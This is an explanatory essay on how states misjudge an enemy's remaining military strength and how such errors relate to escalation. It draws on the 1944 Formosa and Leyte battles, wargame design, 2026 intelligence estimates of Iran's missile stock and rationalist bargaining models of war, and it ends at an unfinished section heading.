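# Misjudging a Rival's Remaining Strength: Escalation in Wars, Wargames and AI Races

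## What does it mean to misjudge a rival's remaining strength?

A state at war rarely knows how much strength its enemy has left. Its leaders rely on an estimate, which affects whether they keep fighting, widen the war or seek a settlement. Historians, political scientists and wargame designers have written about what happens when that estimate is wrong, and the same concern now applies to states and companies competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

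In October 1944 Japan's high command acted on a wrong estimate of the American fleet's remaining strength. For several days from 12 October, Japanese aircraft attacked an American carrier fleet off Formosa, now Taiwan, and their crews reported a great victory. On the morning of the 15th Admiral Soemu Toyoda, commander of the Combined Fleet, ordered an all-out pursuit that included even the warships anchored in Japan's Inland Sea. Tokyo soon announced that its airmen had sunk twelve ships of cruiser size or larger and destroyed another twenty-three. Admiral Shigeru Fukudome, who had overall command of the air attacks, described these events in a U.S. Naval Institute article (1952). He learned after the war that the attacks had seriously damaged only two cruisers. The American force had entered the battle with 17 carriers, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Battle of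 Leyte Gulf in Detail*, and it lost none of them.

Vice Admiral Kiyohide Shima sailed from Japan in pursuit with a force of cruisers and destroyers, but he soon decided that the pilots had wildly inflated their claims and turned back. The error had a more lasting effect on land. Over the summer the Japanese commands had disagreed about how to defend the Philippines. Imperial General Headquarters wanted to fight the decisive battle on Luzon and only delay the invaders elsewhere, while the Southern Army wanted to fight it wherever the Americans attacked. *The Japanese Reaction*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the campaign, describes how the commands agreed to fight at Leyte once they believed that only remnants of the American navy survived. It is less clear whether the error also brought out the main fleet. Toyoda said after the war that he had to gamble his ships in any case,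 since losing the Philippines would have cut them off from either their fuel or their ammunition.

### Strength on paper and strength left

Before a conflict, an analyst can add up a state's total strength from its ships, aircraft, troops and factories, but even that total can be misleading. The Japanese navy had allocated 1,160 aircraft to the three air fleets at the centre of its defence plan, but Fukudome estimated in the U.S. Naval Institute article that about a third of them were not available.

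Once the fighting starts, what matters is remaining strength, meaning what a rival can still bring to bear at a given moment. This includes its surviving stock and whatever it can repair, replace or produce in time. The two damaged American cruisers, Canberra and Houston, stayed afloat and reached safety under tow, but neither was ready again until the war was nearly over, so they did not count as remaining strength for the Leyte campaign. Japanese aircraft sank the battleships California and West Virginia at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, but the US Navy raised, repaired and modernised them, and both were in the fleet at Leyte, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. A planner in Tokyo in 1941 could have correctly left them out of an estimate for the next campaign, but not out of one for the whole war.

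Usable strength can also fall faster than the stock of equipment. Fukudome had 230 fighters over Formosa on the morning of 12 October. He lost about a third of them in the first American wave, including many of the aircraft that led the formations. Anyone counting the surviving fighters would have put his strength at about 150, but only 60 or 70 took off to meet the second wave, and none took off to meet the third.

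### Uncertainty and misestimation

Uncertainty is the range of values an analyst thinks possible, while misestimation is a systematic gap between the believed value and the true one. Suppose a rival has 100 usable missiles. An analyst who puts the number between 50 and 150, with 100 as the best guess, is uncertain but has the right best guess. An analyst who puts it between 20 and 40 is more confident and badly wrong. If S is the true strength and Ŝ is the estimate a given method produces, misestimation is the average gap E[Ŝ] − S over many uses of the method, and uncertainty is how far the analyst thinks S might be from Ŝ.

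The distinction matters in practice because more reports of the same kind can narrow the range of estimates without bringing them closer to the truth. If several crews attack one ship at night and each claims a different ship, adding crews makes the total less accurate. Fukudome knew that airmen exaggerate, so he cut their claims to about a third, based on his own statistical study. That would reduce the announced total of 35 ships to about 12. He later wrote that the true figure was less than a tenth of the claims, so even his corrected estimate was more than three times the true figure.

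Estimates are seldom so easy to prove wrong. The political scientist Jervis (1988) pointed out in *War and Misperception* that only war can settle the true military balance, and that most estimates are probabilistic. An adviser who gives an outcome nine chances in ten may have judged the odds correctly even if it doesn't happen. Jervis also distinguished between whether a belief matched reality and whether it was a reasonable inference from the information available at the time, two standards that historians tend to conflate. Misestimation concerns the first. Fukudome's estimate was wrong, though his method was not foolish. His staff questioned the returning crews closely, and he discounted their claims but had no firm ground for rejecting the rest.

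Overestimating the damage to a rival means underestimating its remaining strength. In the naval battle at Leyte, ten days later, commanders made errors in both directions. *The Japanese Reaction* recounts that Admiral William Halsey believed American aircraft had severely damaged the main Japanese gunnery force, so he left a strait unguarded and took his own fleet north after a group of Japanese carriers. The carriers were a decoy with few aircraft aboard. Halsey had underestimated the gunnery force and overestimated the carriers. The gunnery force came through the strait and met a much weaker American group, but then withdrew because its commander, Takeo Kurita, expected heavier air attacks if he went on. The Army historian believes Kurita gave up a victory by withdrawing. Halsey later argued that Kurita could have done only minor damage, so it remains open whether Kurita overestimated the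 opposition he faced.

### Capabilities and intentions

Jervis distinguished misperceptions of a rival's capabilities from misperceptions of its intentions, meaning its motives and goals, the risks it will run and how it will respond to threats or concessions. He drew examples of both from the Second World War. Few people expected the German offensive of 1940 to defeat France, which was a mistake about capability. Hitler misjudged Britain's will when he doubted in the summer of 1939 that it would fight, and again in the spring of 1940 when he expected it to make peace.

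An observer can judge a rival's strength correctly and still misjudge how the rival will use it. In 1944 American naval intelligence correctly judged that Japan's new carrier pilots would not be ready before the spring of 1945. Its analysts therefore expected Japan to hold its half-trained airmen back until then, but Japan sent them into battle off Formosa in October 1944.

The two kinds of error are also easy to confuse afterwards. Jervis observed that when a rival does something unwelcome and unexpected, decision-makers usually conclude that they misread its motives, when they may have misread its situation. A state that fights on longer than its enemy thought it could can look fanatical when it simply has more strength left.

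Jervis thought that a state could overestimate or underestimate both an adversary's strength and its hostility, and that war is especially likely when it underestimates the strength and exaggerates the hostility. He offered this tentatively, based on a review of cases rather than a count of wars. He added that leaders often estimate an enemy's capabilities after they have chosen a policy, and adjust the estimate to fit it.

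### Escalation

Escalation is a step that makes a conflict more intense or widens its targets, weapons, area or participants. Vertical escalation makes the fighting more severe by using heavier weapons, attacking more valuable targets or committing more force, as when Toyoda ordered surface ships into what had been an air battle. Horizontal escalation spreads the fighting to new territory or brings in new states, as when China entered the Korean War in 1950.

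Some steps both extend a war to new territory and hit heavier targets. In 1953 American intelligence analysts considered how China and the Soviet Union would respond to military pressure designed to force an armistice in Korea, including operations across the Chinese border that might destroy Manchuria's industry. The analysts, whose paper Jervis quotes, thought the Communist governments would probably accept an armistice if they saw the choice clearly beforehand. But they also thought it would be very hard to make the choice that clear, and that once the attacks had begun, the prestige at stake would make it harder for those governments to give way.

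Leaders may refuse terms because they wrongly think the enemy is nearly defeated. This can prolong the war, but it is not escalation if the war continues at the same level.

### Wargames and adjudication

Nobody can rerun a war with a corrected estimate, so researchers and armed forces use games. A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players' decisions affect what happens next. Its modern form dates from Prussia in the 1820s, when two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote instructions for representing tactical manoeuvres. The British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) lists armed forces, businesses, emergency services, academics and humanitarian organisations among the users. In a tabletop exercise, a related but looser format, participants talk through their response to a scenario, usually with few formal rules.

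A British Army game of 1905, which Major General J. M. Grierson ran over five months, was meant to inform the people who commissioned it rather than to train the players. It simulated a war between Germany and France in which Britain would send troops across the Channel. The Admiralty had expected a convoy of 42 vessels to ship the troops in seven days. In the game, only 22 vessels were operating by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. The players found that the Admiralty had overestimated Britain's own strength, again by misjudging what would be ready in time.

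Definitions of a wargame differ on who may play. The *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, from NATO Allied Command Transformation, requires people to make the decisions; if an automated system makes them, the exercise counts as computer-assisted analysis. Peter Perla's 2011 definition, which appears in Wargame Developments' *Wargaming*, requires only players who represent the opposing sides and whose decisions affect events. Experiments in which the players are language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are therefore not wargames under NATO's definition, though they arguably are under Perla's.

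*Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming* (Lytwyn, 2017) describes how a game about escalation runs, by a designer of such games at SAIC, an American defence contractor. Each team of specialists represents a country. The teams receive a scenario, debate it and submit a plan, including what they will do if the other side takes certain steps. A control team works out how the plans interact and sends each team an update, and the teams plan again. Because the game stops between moves, an analyst can look back and find the action that made the crisis worse. Teams also record what they meant to signal and how they read the other side's moves, so the analyst can compare the two.

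The control team handles adjudication, the process of deciding the results of moves. NATO Allied Command Transformation lists four broad methods: expert judgment, agreement among the players, calculation by a model or simulation, and fixed rules. Suppose one side bombs the other's airfields. An experienced officer might rule that half the aircraft survive, while a table based on past campaigns might give a quarter. The choice of method can therefore change the balance of forces at the start of the next move, even if the players make the same decision. Designers can also withhold or distort what each team learns about the result, which can mislead teams about remaining strength.

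According to NATO's handbook, no two wargames turn out alike, their results depend heavily on who plays, and they are not predictive. Admiral Chester Nimitz recalled in 1950 that the US Navy's prewar games had anticipated everything in the Pacific except the kamikaze, the suicide air attacks of the war's last phase. This is the recollection of a victorious commander, but the exception he named concerned what Japan was willing to do with the aircraft it had left.

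### From wars to races

A capability race is a contest in which rivals try to reach or keep a technological lead. AI researchers and governments are most concerned about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Rivals in such a race also act on estimates of each other, but they need not be fighting, and a rival's strength may be growing as they watch. The closest wartime parallel is probably a state's fear of being overtaken. Jervis noted that German leaders in 1914 believed that waiting would weaken their position and that a quick victory would soon be impossible.

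Three questions connect the wars, the games and the race.

Misjudging a rival's remaining strength may accompany escalation without causing it. Jervis found that misperception almost always accompanies war, so finding an error before an escalation does little to show that the error caused it. States also go to war knowing the risks. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army estimated a 50 percent chance of victory and its navy expected to lose half its forces. To show that an error mattered, one has to argue that leaders would have chosen differently with the right figure.

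A game or formal model can represent the same process in an AI race only if it includes a quantity that the rivals can misjudge. A laboratory's lead is harder to define than a missile count, and outsiders may have no agreed way to measure it, even afterwards.

Some of the designers' choices limit what a wargame can show about real crises. Every game contains hand-set assumptions, meaning numbers, rules or scenario facts that designers choose and play does not test. Each side's true strength is often one of them. The opening situation is another. Lytwyn advised designers of escalation games to start with the teams already in a state of tension and to give them incentives to develop military options. That is sensible when time is short and the purpose is to study how a crisis grows, but it means that how often these games end in escalation is a poor guide to how often real crises do.

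## How do states count what an enemy has left, and why do they get it wrong?

A state cannot inspect its enemy's depots in the middle of a war, so it keeps accounts. It starts with the stock the enemy had when the fighting began, adds what the enemy has since built or repaired, and subtracts what the enemy has lost or used up:

S(t) = S₀ + P + R − L − U

S₀ is the starting stock, and P, R, L and U are the amounts the enemy has produced, repaired, lost and used by time t. The attacker rarely knows any of these exactly, so it estimates each one, and the error in its final figure is the net total of the errors in those estimates. Sometimes the errors cancel, so an attacker that overlooks some of the enemy's factories and also fails to count some of its own successful strikes may end up close to the truth by luck.

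Suppose a rival starts with 1,000 weapons, makes 50 a month, loses 100 a month to enemy strikes, and neither repairs nor fires any. The attacker knows the starting stock and production rate but counts 200 losses a month. After five months, it believes the rival has 1,000 + 250 − 1,000 = 250 weapons left. The true figure is 1,000 + 250 − 500 = 750.

The attacker thinks the stock is falling by 150 a month, so it expects the rival to run out in a little under seven months. In fact the stock is falling by 50 a month and will last 20 months. The attacker has counted twice the true losses, but its forecast is wrong by a factor of three, because production replaces half of the true losses but only a quarter of the counted ones. If the rival made 100 weapons a month, it would never run out, but an attacker that still counted 200 losses a month would expect it to run out in ten months.

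Other mistakes have different effects. In every row of this table, the enemy actually has 750 weapons left after five months and none after 20.

| What the attacker believes | Expected stock after 5 months | Expected time to exhaustion |
|---|---|---|
| The correct figures | 750 | 20 months |
| Losses are 200 a month, not 100 | 250 | under 7 months |
| Production is zero, not 50 a month | 500 | 10 months |
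| The starting stock was 700, not 1,000 | 450 | 14 months |
| All three mistakes together | 0 | 3.5 months |

An error in the starting stock stays the same size throughout the war, while an error in a monthly rate adds to the total every month. Here the error from the wrong starting figure is larger than the error from overcounted losses for the first three months, and smaller after that.

### Where the errors come from

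The figure for losses comes from battle damage assessment, an estimate made after attacks of what was destroyed and what still works. Analysts use crews' reports, video, satellite pictures and intercepted messages. They judge the physical damage, such as a hole in a roof, and then whether the equipment under the roof still works. A picture from above often shows only the physical damage.

An attacker can count the same launcher twice even if no two crews claim the same hit. A wrecked launcher may look intact from the air, so another crew hits it a week later and the attacker counts it again. Decoys also inflate the count. If an attacker hits 200 apparent launchers each month and half are dummies, it destroys 100 but counts 200, as in the example.

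A state can also hide its weapons by spreading them out, moving them or putting them underground. Analysts may then start with too low a figure because they never located some weapons, or count trapped weapons as destroyed. Suppose the attacker in the example does put 200 weapons out of action each month, but destroys only 100 and seals the other 100 inside tunnels. After five months the rival has 250 weapons it can fire, just as the attacker believes. If a ceasefire then gives it time to dig out the sealed weapons, it has 750. The attacker's count was right only for the short term, as with the battleships sunk at Pearl Harbor.

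A rival can repair weapons, often out of sight, that analysts have already counted as lost. Its production is hard to judge from damage to factories, because it may have had spare capacity or may keep assembling weapons from parts it stored before the war. The estimate of its starting force comes from peacetime intelligence, and an error there distorts every percentage based on it. Destroying 300 launchers removes 60 percent of a force of 500, but only 30 percent of a force of 1,000.

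Analysts also work for people who want a particular answer. Commanders want their strikes to have succeeded, and a government that has promised victory wants to announce it. An analyst under this pressure may record doubtful cases as kills, and several hundred such calls add up to an underestimate of what the enemy has left. Jervis observed a similar tendency among leaders, who often fit their estimates to a policy they have already chosen. An armed force that wants more time or munitions has an incentive to overestimate the enemy instead, because a stronger enemy helps justify the request.

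### The count in Iran, March to May 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and destroying its missiles was one of their main aims. On 9 March President Donald Trump told CBS News that Iran had "nothing left in a military sense". On 26 March he said it had "very few rockets left". On 8 April, as a ceasefire began, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Iran's military "combat-ineffective for years to come".

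American intelligence agencies were much less certain. In late March, five people familiar with their figures told Reuters that the United States could confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's missiles. Four of them said bombing had probably damaged, destroyed or buried another third, according to Dawn's version of the story, *US can only confirm about a third of Iran’s missile arsenal destroyed* (2026). On the day of Trump's remark about rockets, Iran fired 15 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates.

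In early April, CNN's sources estimated that about half of Iran's launchers and about half of its drones were still intact. By early May the estimates were higher. People with knowledge of classified assessments told The New York Times that Iran still had about 70 percent of its mobile launchers and about 70 percent of its pre-war missiles, and had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the oil the world uses. These figures appear in *U.S. Intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, The Spokesman-Review's reprint of the Times story.

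The March and May figures for missiles can be reconciled. If the United States had confirmed the loss of a third and was unsure about another third, Iran had between one third and two thirds left. The May figure of about 70 percent is at the top of that range, allowing for rounding, as one would expect if most of the doubtful missiles had survived and Iran had recovered them. The agencies may have given a wide range in March rather than made a large error, while the president spoke as if Iran had less than a third left.

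Outside critics of the president also gave low figures. Nicole Grajewski, a specialist on Iran's missile forces at Sciences Po in Paris, thought the administration had overstated its success, but in March she estimated that Iran retained about 30 percent of its missile capability. A senior Israeli military official gave a similar count, claiming that more than 335 launchers, or 70 percent of Iran's launch capacity, had been "neutralised".

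### Destroyed, blocked and restored

Much of the gap between the claims and the assessments comes from counting blocked weapons as destroyed. The Pentagon had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for possible wars with China and North Korea. Officials explained in the New York Times story that it therefore chose to seal many entrances to Iran's underground sites rather than try to destroy the sites and their contents. By early May Iran had regained access to about 90 percent of its underground missile facilities, and the agencies judged these "partially or fully operational". That description includes sites with only part of their former capability, so the figure does not mean that 90 percent of the original capability had returned.

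Iran's launchers show how quickly blocked equipment can return to use. Iran had access to about half of them when the ceasefire began on 8 April. It then dug out another 100, which raised the share to around 60 percent, according to US officials cited in Report's *Iran still able to access around 70% of its pre-war missile stocks* (2026), an April summary of New York Times reporting. The officials expected Iran to have about 70 percent of its pre-war missiles once it finished digging. Little or none of this recovery required new launchers or missiles.

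If 100 launchers raised the share by ten percentage points, Iran had about 1,000 launchers before the war. Israel's claim of 335 launchers, or 70 percent, implies a total of about 480. The American percentages are rounded, so 1,000 is a rough figure, but if the total had been 480, the same 100 launchers would have raised the share by about 21 points. The two governments probably counted different kinds of launcher or began with different estimates. If Iran had 1,000 launchers, Israel's 335 would be a third of the force, and an analyst could accept every claimed hit and still conclude that most launchers had survived.

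Even the two reports that Iran had half its launchers may not be based on the same count. CNN's figure may have included launchers that strikes had buried but not destroyed, as its sources cautioned in Business Standard's *Iran has significant missile capability despite US-Israel strikes*. The later figure covered launchers that Iran had access to. An analyst who read the two numbers as a series could wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

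Iran's navy was easier to assess, because large ships are hard to hide in tunnels and Iran could not recover sunken ones during a ceasefire. US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, claimed in March to have sunk 92 percent of the navy's large vessels. But sinking them did not remove the threat to shipping, which also came from coastal missile sites.

### The problem of the starting figure

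The missile totals are harder to reconcile. An Israeli estimate put Iran's pre-war arsenal at close to 2,500 ballistic missiles. Becca Wasser of Bloomberg Economics used official reports from Israel and the Gulf states to count at least 1,850 fired by mid-April, according to *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says*, a Bloomberg story in The Spokesman-Review. Those figures would leave Iran with about 650 missiles at most, before allowing for any that the bombing destroyed, whereas 70 percent of 2,500 is 1,750.

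Iran could hardly have built the missing 1,100 missiles during six weeks of bombing. If it had 70 percent of its pre-war stock left after firing 1,850 missiles, it must have started with more than 6,000, even if the strikes destroyed none. More likely, the figures cover different weapons. In Dawn's report, Israeli officials described the 2,500 as missiles that could reach Israel. Iran also fired at Gulf states close enough for shorter-range missiles, and the American figure for May included cruise missiles. The United States had not disclosed its own estimate of the pre-war stock, so outsiders could not convert the 70 percent into a number of missiles.

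One of Reuters' sources said the count was difficult partly because the number of missiles in underground bunkers before the war was unknown. A senior American official doubted that there would ever be an accurate number. Without one, it is impossible to say how far off anyone's estimate was. The May assessments are better evidence than a speech, but they are still estimates, and the public knows of them only through anonymous officials who chose what to disclose.

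The Pentagon's preferred public measure was the fall in Iranian launches rather than the number of missiles Iran had left. On 19 March Hegseth announced that Iranian missile attacks on American forces had fallen by 90 percent since the war began. *Exclusivo* (WTOP News, 2026), the Spanish version of CNN's story, noted that the Pentagon had stressed this fall more than the number of missiles destroyed. Fewer launches could mean that Iran had fewer missiles, that it could not reach its launchers, or that it was saving missiles for later. Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman and former Marine, suggested that Iran was saving them. Central Command also published the number of targets it had struck, which passed 13,000 by 6 April. That number measures how much the attacker has done, and it can rise every day without showing how many missiles remain.

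### What officials claimed and what they believed

A false public claim is a misestimation only if the person making it believes it. Leaders at war may also call an enemy beaten to discourage it, reassure voters or justify a ceasefire. Trump's remarks on 26 March were less confident than his phrase about the rockets. He went on to say that even if a campaign eliminated 99 percent of Iran's missiles, the remaining one percent would be unacceptable, because a single missile could hit a ship worth a billion dollars.

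Hegseth's statements also changed. About a week after he said Iran's forces would be combat-ineffective for years, he told Iran's leaders, in comments quoted by Bloomberg, that the United States knew which military assets they were moving while they were "digging out of bombed-out and devastated facilities". By then, at least, he knew that Iran was recovering equipment. On the same day, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Iran retained "thousands of missiles and one-way attack UAVs" (drones that explode on their targets).

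The New York Times read the May assessments as a sign that Trump and his military advisers had overestimated the damage American forces could do to missile sites and underestimated Iran's ability to recover. That is plausible, but the assessments record only what analysts thought in May, not what the president expected in February or which figures he accepted in April.

The evidence is better for public pressure on those who reported Iran's strength than for pressure on the analysts. In May Trump called it "virtual treason" to suggest that Iran's military was doing well, and his spokeswoman said that anyone who thought it had rebuilt was delusional or a mouthpiece for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Statements like these could make an analyst cautious. But the agencies had already produced the unwelcome figures, and their November estimate was unwelcome too, so any pressure to report success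 did not stop them.

### From the ceasefire to November

The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July and the two sides resumed strikes. Iran was firing, losing and building missiles at the same time, so analysts could no longer explain changes in its stock by observing its digging alone.

In mid-November American officials told The Wall Street Journal that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles. Even the lower figure was more than half of the estimated pre-war stock, which implies a February estimate below 3,000. Bloomberg reported another intelligence estimate, that Iran could produce around 50 ballistic missiles a month. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* cites both estimates. Bloomberg's source, an unnamed Western official, thought that Iran had at least 1,700 missiles, and Israeli officials thought it had more than 1,500.

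The agencies had low confidence in their range because they found it hard to track how many missiles Iran had in storage or ready to launch. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, told the Journal that confidence in such work can be "extremely low" even with all the classified information. The range spans 1,000 missiles, which would take Iran 20 months to build at 50 a month. At that rate, Iran could have built about 300 in the six months or so since the May assessments, too few to show up reliably in so wide a range. The published figures therefore cannot show whether Iran had more missiles in November than in May.

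The production figure may be a poor guide to future output, because Iran was building missiles partly from components it had gathered before the war, according to officials cited in Israel National News' *US intelligence* (2026), the fuller account of the Journal's story. If those parts run out, output may fall unless Iran can make or import more. World Israel News' *Iran developing new missiles as regime weighs military action* (2026) reports that later in November, researchers at two American groups, the Institute for the Study of War and the Critical Threats Project, concluded from footage of underground sites that Iran had continued to make missiles, but could not determine how far it had refilled its stock.

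### Which decisions the estimates influenced

America's own munitions stock was the one that most clearly figured in an American decision in the summer. On 24 July Trump and his advisers discussed a major escalation against Iran. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him that the military could carry out the options but warned that they would further deplete its munitions. Vice President JD Vance argued for diplomacy, and Trump put the escalation off. ABC News' *Why Trump held off on latest Iran escalation threat* (2026) cites sources who called munitions one of many factors. Their account does not include the number of missiles Iran had left.

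The same stock-and-flow calculation applies to the attacker's munitions. In the first weeks of the war, the United States fired more than 1,300 Patriot interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles. The manufacturer made about 650 a year, so replacing them would take about two years if the United States fired no more. The American government knew its own starting stock and production rate, so this estimate was much firmer than any it had for Iran.

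By November, unnamed officials had told The Wall Street Journal that Iran's recovery had affected President Trump's thinking about whether to launch more strikes. This is the most direct evidence in the case that an estimate influenced a decision about escalation, and it suggests that the effect was towards restraint. But the officials did not explain how much weight Trump gave to the estimate or which end of the range he had in mind.

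Reuters' account of the same debate, published by NDTV as *Trump May Hold Off New Attacks On Iran, But There's A Condition*, lists other reasons for holding off. Intelligence agencies had judged that new strikes would not significantly change Iran's demands in negotiations, and that the American naval blockade and sanctions were hurting its economy. Stocks of some American munitions had fallen to worrying levels. On 31 October Trump told Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman that he planned to attack after the November elections, and the crown prince urged him to wait because sanctions were working. The account does not list Iran's missile count as a reason, but it may have mattered indirectly, since other officials told the Journal that Gulf allies opposed a new campaign for fear of Iranian retaliation.

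American commanders also moved many military assets to Israel, which they considered safer, after Iranian missiles and drones damaged bases and radars in the region. That decision reflects what Iran could visibly do, and it would have made sense whether Iran had 1,500 missiles or 2,500.

Israel and the Gulf states drew opposite conclusions from Iran's surviving arsenal, so the estimate alone did not determine what a government wanted to do. Israeli officials believed that Iran had more than 1,500 ballistic missiles and lobbied Washington for another campaign. Israel's own military intelligence warned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that an attack could start a war on several fronts, according to an Israeli television report summarised in Gulf News' *Has Iran’s surviving missile arsenal changed Trump’s war calculations?*.

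The larger decisions of the spring are harder to explain. Trump accepted the April ceasefire while claiming that the United States had exceeded all its military objectives. That belief may have led him to stop, or he may have made the claim because he had already decided to. No official in these accounts attributes the ceasefire, or the return to fighting in July, to a mistaken count of Iranian missiles. There is also no evidence that a correct figure in March would have changed American policy.

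At the end of November, the United States was maintaining its blockade, and Trump had indicated that strikes could resume after the new year if diplomacy failed. Senior Iranians were threatening to break the blockade by force. An adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament called doing so legitimate but admitted that Iran had not finished preparing for it. Iran's leaders would have to make their own estimate of American strength, including how many interceptors the United States had left.

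## Why would a wrong estimate lead a state to escalate?

In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength, and end when the fighting has brought them to agree. A state in a dispute bases its demands on what it thinks it could win by force. If both states expect to win a great deal, no division of the disputed territory can satisfy them both.

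Blainey attributed much of the disagreement to irrational moods, such as nationalist fervour. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked whether rational leaders could end up fighting too. War between rational leaders is puzzling because it destroys things that both sides value. Both would have done better to agree beforehand to the settlement that the war eventually produces.

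### The bargain that a wrong estimate rules out

In Fearon's model, states A and B dispute a divisible prize with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p. The costs of war are cA for A and cB for B, in the same units as the prize. Fighting is therefore worth p − cA to A, so A will refuse any smaller share. It is worth 1 − p − cB to B, so B will let A have up to p + cB. If the two states agree on p, both prefer any division between these limits to war, and the width of this range is cA + cB.

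Suppose war would do each side damage worth 0.1 of the disputed prize, and both put A's chance of winning at 0.6. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize is acceptable to both. Now suppose A comes to think B is nearly exhausted and raises its estimate of its own chance to 0.85. A will demand at least 0.75, but B, which knows its own strength, will still concede no more than 0.7, so no division is acceptable to both.

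More generally, let pA be A's estimate of its own chance of winning and pB be B's estimate of that same chance. A demands at least pA − cA and B concedes at most pB + cB, so there is no deal if

pA − pB > cA + cB

A wrong estimate leads to war only if the two sides disagree about A's chance of winning. If both wrongly put that chance at 0.85, they could settle on any share for A between 0.75 and 0.95. B would get a worse deal than its strength justified, but there would be no war.

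Miscounting weapons can produce this kind of disagreement. Suppose, for illustration, that A's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined weapons, and that A has 1,125 weapons to B's 750. A's true chance is then 0.6. The attacker that counted double its rival's real losses for five months believed the rival had 250 weapons left when it had 750. If A made the same mistake about B, it would put its chance at about 0.82. In this model, that error is just large enough to rule out a deal.

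| Weapons A thinks B has left | A's estimate of its own chance | Least A will accept | Deals that B would also accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 (correct) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.59 to 0.70 |
| 250 | 0.82 | 0.72 | None |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.75 | None |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | None |

A can miss a third of B's weapons and still reach an agreement, but no agreement is possible if its estimate falls below about 280. If each side lost 0.2 by fighting instead of 0.1, B would concede up to 0.8, and A could settle even if it thought B had only 250 weapons. So the same mistake is more likely to prevent a settlement when both sides expect to lose little by fighting.

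### Why rivals do not correct each other

Fearon pointed out that two rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they disagree, one must know something the other doesn't, such as how well one side's troops fight or how many missiles it has in tunnels. But both would gain from sharing that information, because they could then find a deal that avoids war. Blainey's account is therefore incomplete without an explanation of why leaders withhold this information.

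A weak state gains by claiming to be strong, so its rival has no reason to believe the claim. Fearon showed that if state B loses nothing by announcing its strength, state A will generally make the same demand whatever B announces. Proving strength can also be dangerous, because a state that revealed its hidden launchers to show how many it had would also show the enemy where to bomb.

Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, it had no good way to correct Russia's low estimate of its strength. Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese army gave itself even odds, so the two sides' estimated chances of winning added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had much better intelligence on Russian forces in the region, and it knew what a decade of reform and training had done for its own army. But the Russians would not have believed an announcement about the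 quality of Japanese troops, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. Russia refused any real compromise, and historians treat its confidence as a major cause of the war.

A state can make its claims more believable by doing something a weaker state would be afraid to do, such as mobilising its army. But this works because it creates a real danger of war.

Fearon also disagreed with Blainey's view that states that agree on their relative power are very unlikely to fight. States A and B may agree on who would win, but A may not know how much B is willing to suffer. A larger demand gains A more if B gives way, but it also makes B more likely to fight.

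A state can take the same kind of gamble over an enemy's strength, as Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, showed with a simple model. A state makes one final offer to an opponent that may be strong or weak. Either kind of opponent will accept a generous offer, but only a weak one will accept a mean offer, and a strong one will fight. The state does better with the mean offer unless it thinks the probability of a strong opponent is above

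k = (pS − pW) / (pS − pW + cA + cB)

where pS and pW are the strong and weak opponents' chances of winning.

Suppose B's chance of winning is 0.4 if it is strong and 0.15 if it is weak, and that war again costs each side 0.1. Then k is about 0.56. If A thinks the two cases are equally likely, a generous offer leaves A with 0.70. A mean offer leaves A with 0.95 if B is weak but results in a war worth 0.50 to A if B is strong, an average of 0.725. A will therefore choose the mean offer, which leads to war half the time.

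If the odds really are even, A has not misestimated them. It was uncertain and took a reasonable risk. *War Is in the Error Term*, a 1999 article by the political scientist Erik Gartzke, concludes from cases like this that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

A wrong estimate changes A's choice when it moves A's belief across the threshold. Suppose A's evidence, read correctly, gives an 80 percent chance that B is strong, but inflated damage reports lead A to believe the odds are even. At the correct odds, the mean offer is worth 0.59 on average, less than the 0.70 A could have had by settling. Because of the mistake, A makes the mean offer anyway, and it ends in war four times out of five.

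### Learning during a war

In Fearon's basic model, war is a single event that ends the bargaining. Real wars last months or years, so each side has time to discover that it was wrong. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models two sides that bargain while they fight and settle when they have learned enough about each other. According to *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007), Donald Wittman made a similar argument in 1979, and R. Harrison Wagner and Robert Powell later built on it.

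States can learn from battles, whose results neither side can fake, and from the offers each side makes and rejects. A state can manipulate its offers, but in Slantchev's model they are more informative than battles. An enemy that turns down harsh terms and accepts another month of losses has given some evidence that it can hold out. Slantchev (2006) corrected one result in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, about how long agreement would take, because he had miscalculated one side's beliefs.

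Learning can still be slow. An event is informative only if it is more likely under one explanation than under another, and a fall in launches like Iran's may be equally likely under each. The enemy may also be rebuilding, so what the attacker learned in March may be out of date by May.

Peace talks can mislead as well. In *Words of War*, as UCLA describes it, the political scientist Eric Min distinguishes sincere negotiations from those a state uses for another purpose, such as gaining political support or preparing its forces to fight again. An attacker that suspects its rival of negotiating insincerely will learn less from the rival's offers.

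Leaders who fit their estimates to a policy they have already chosen will also learn slowly. Jervis observed that commitment to a policy often grows in small steps, without anyone carefully studying how the enemy is likely to react.

### The case for one more push

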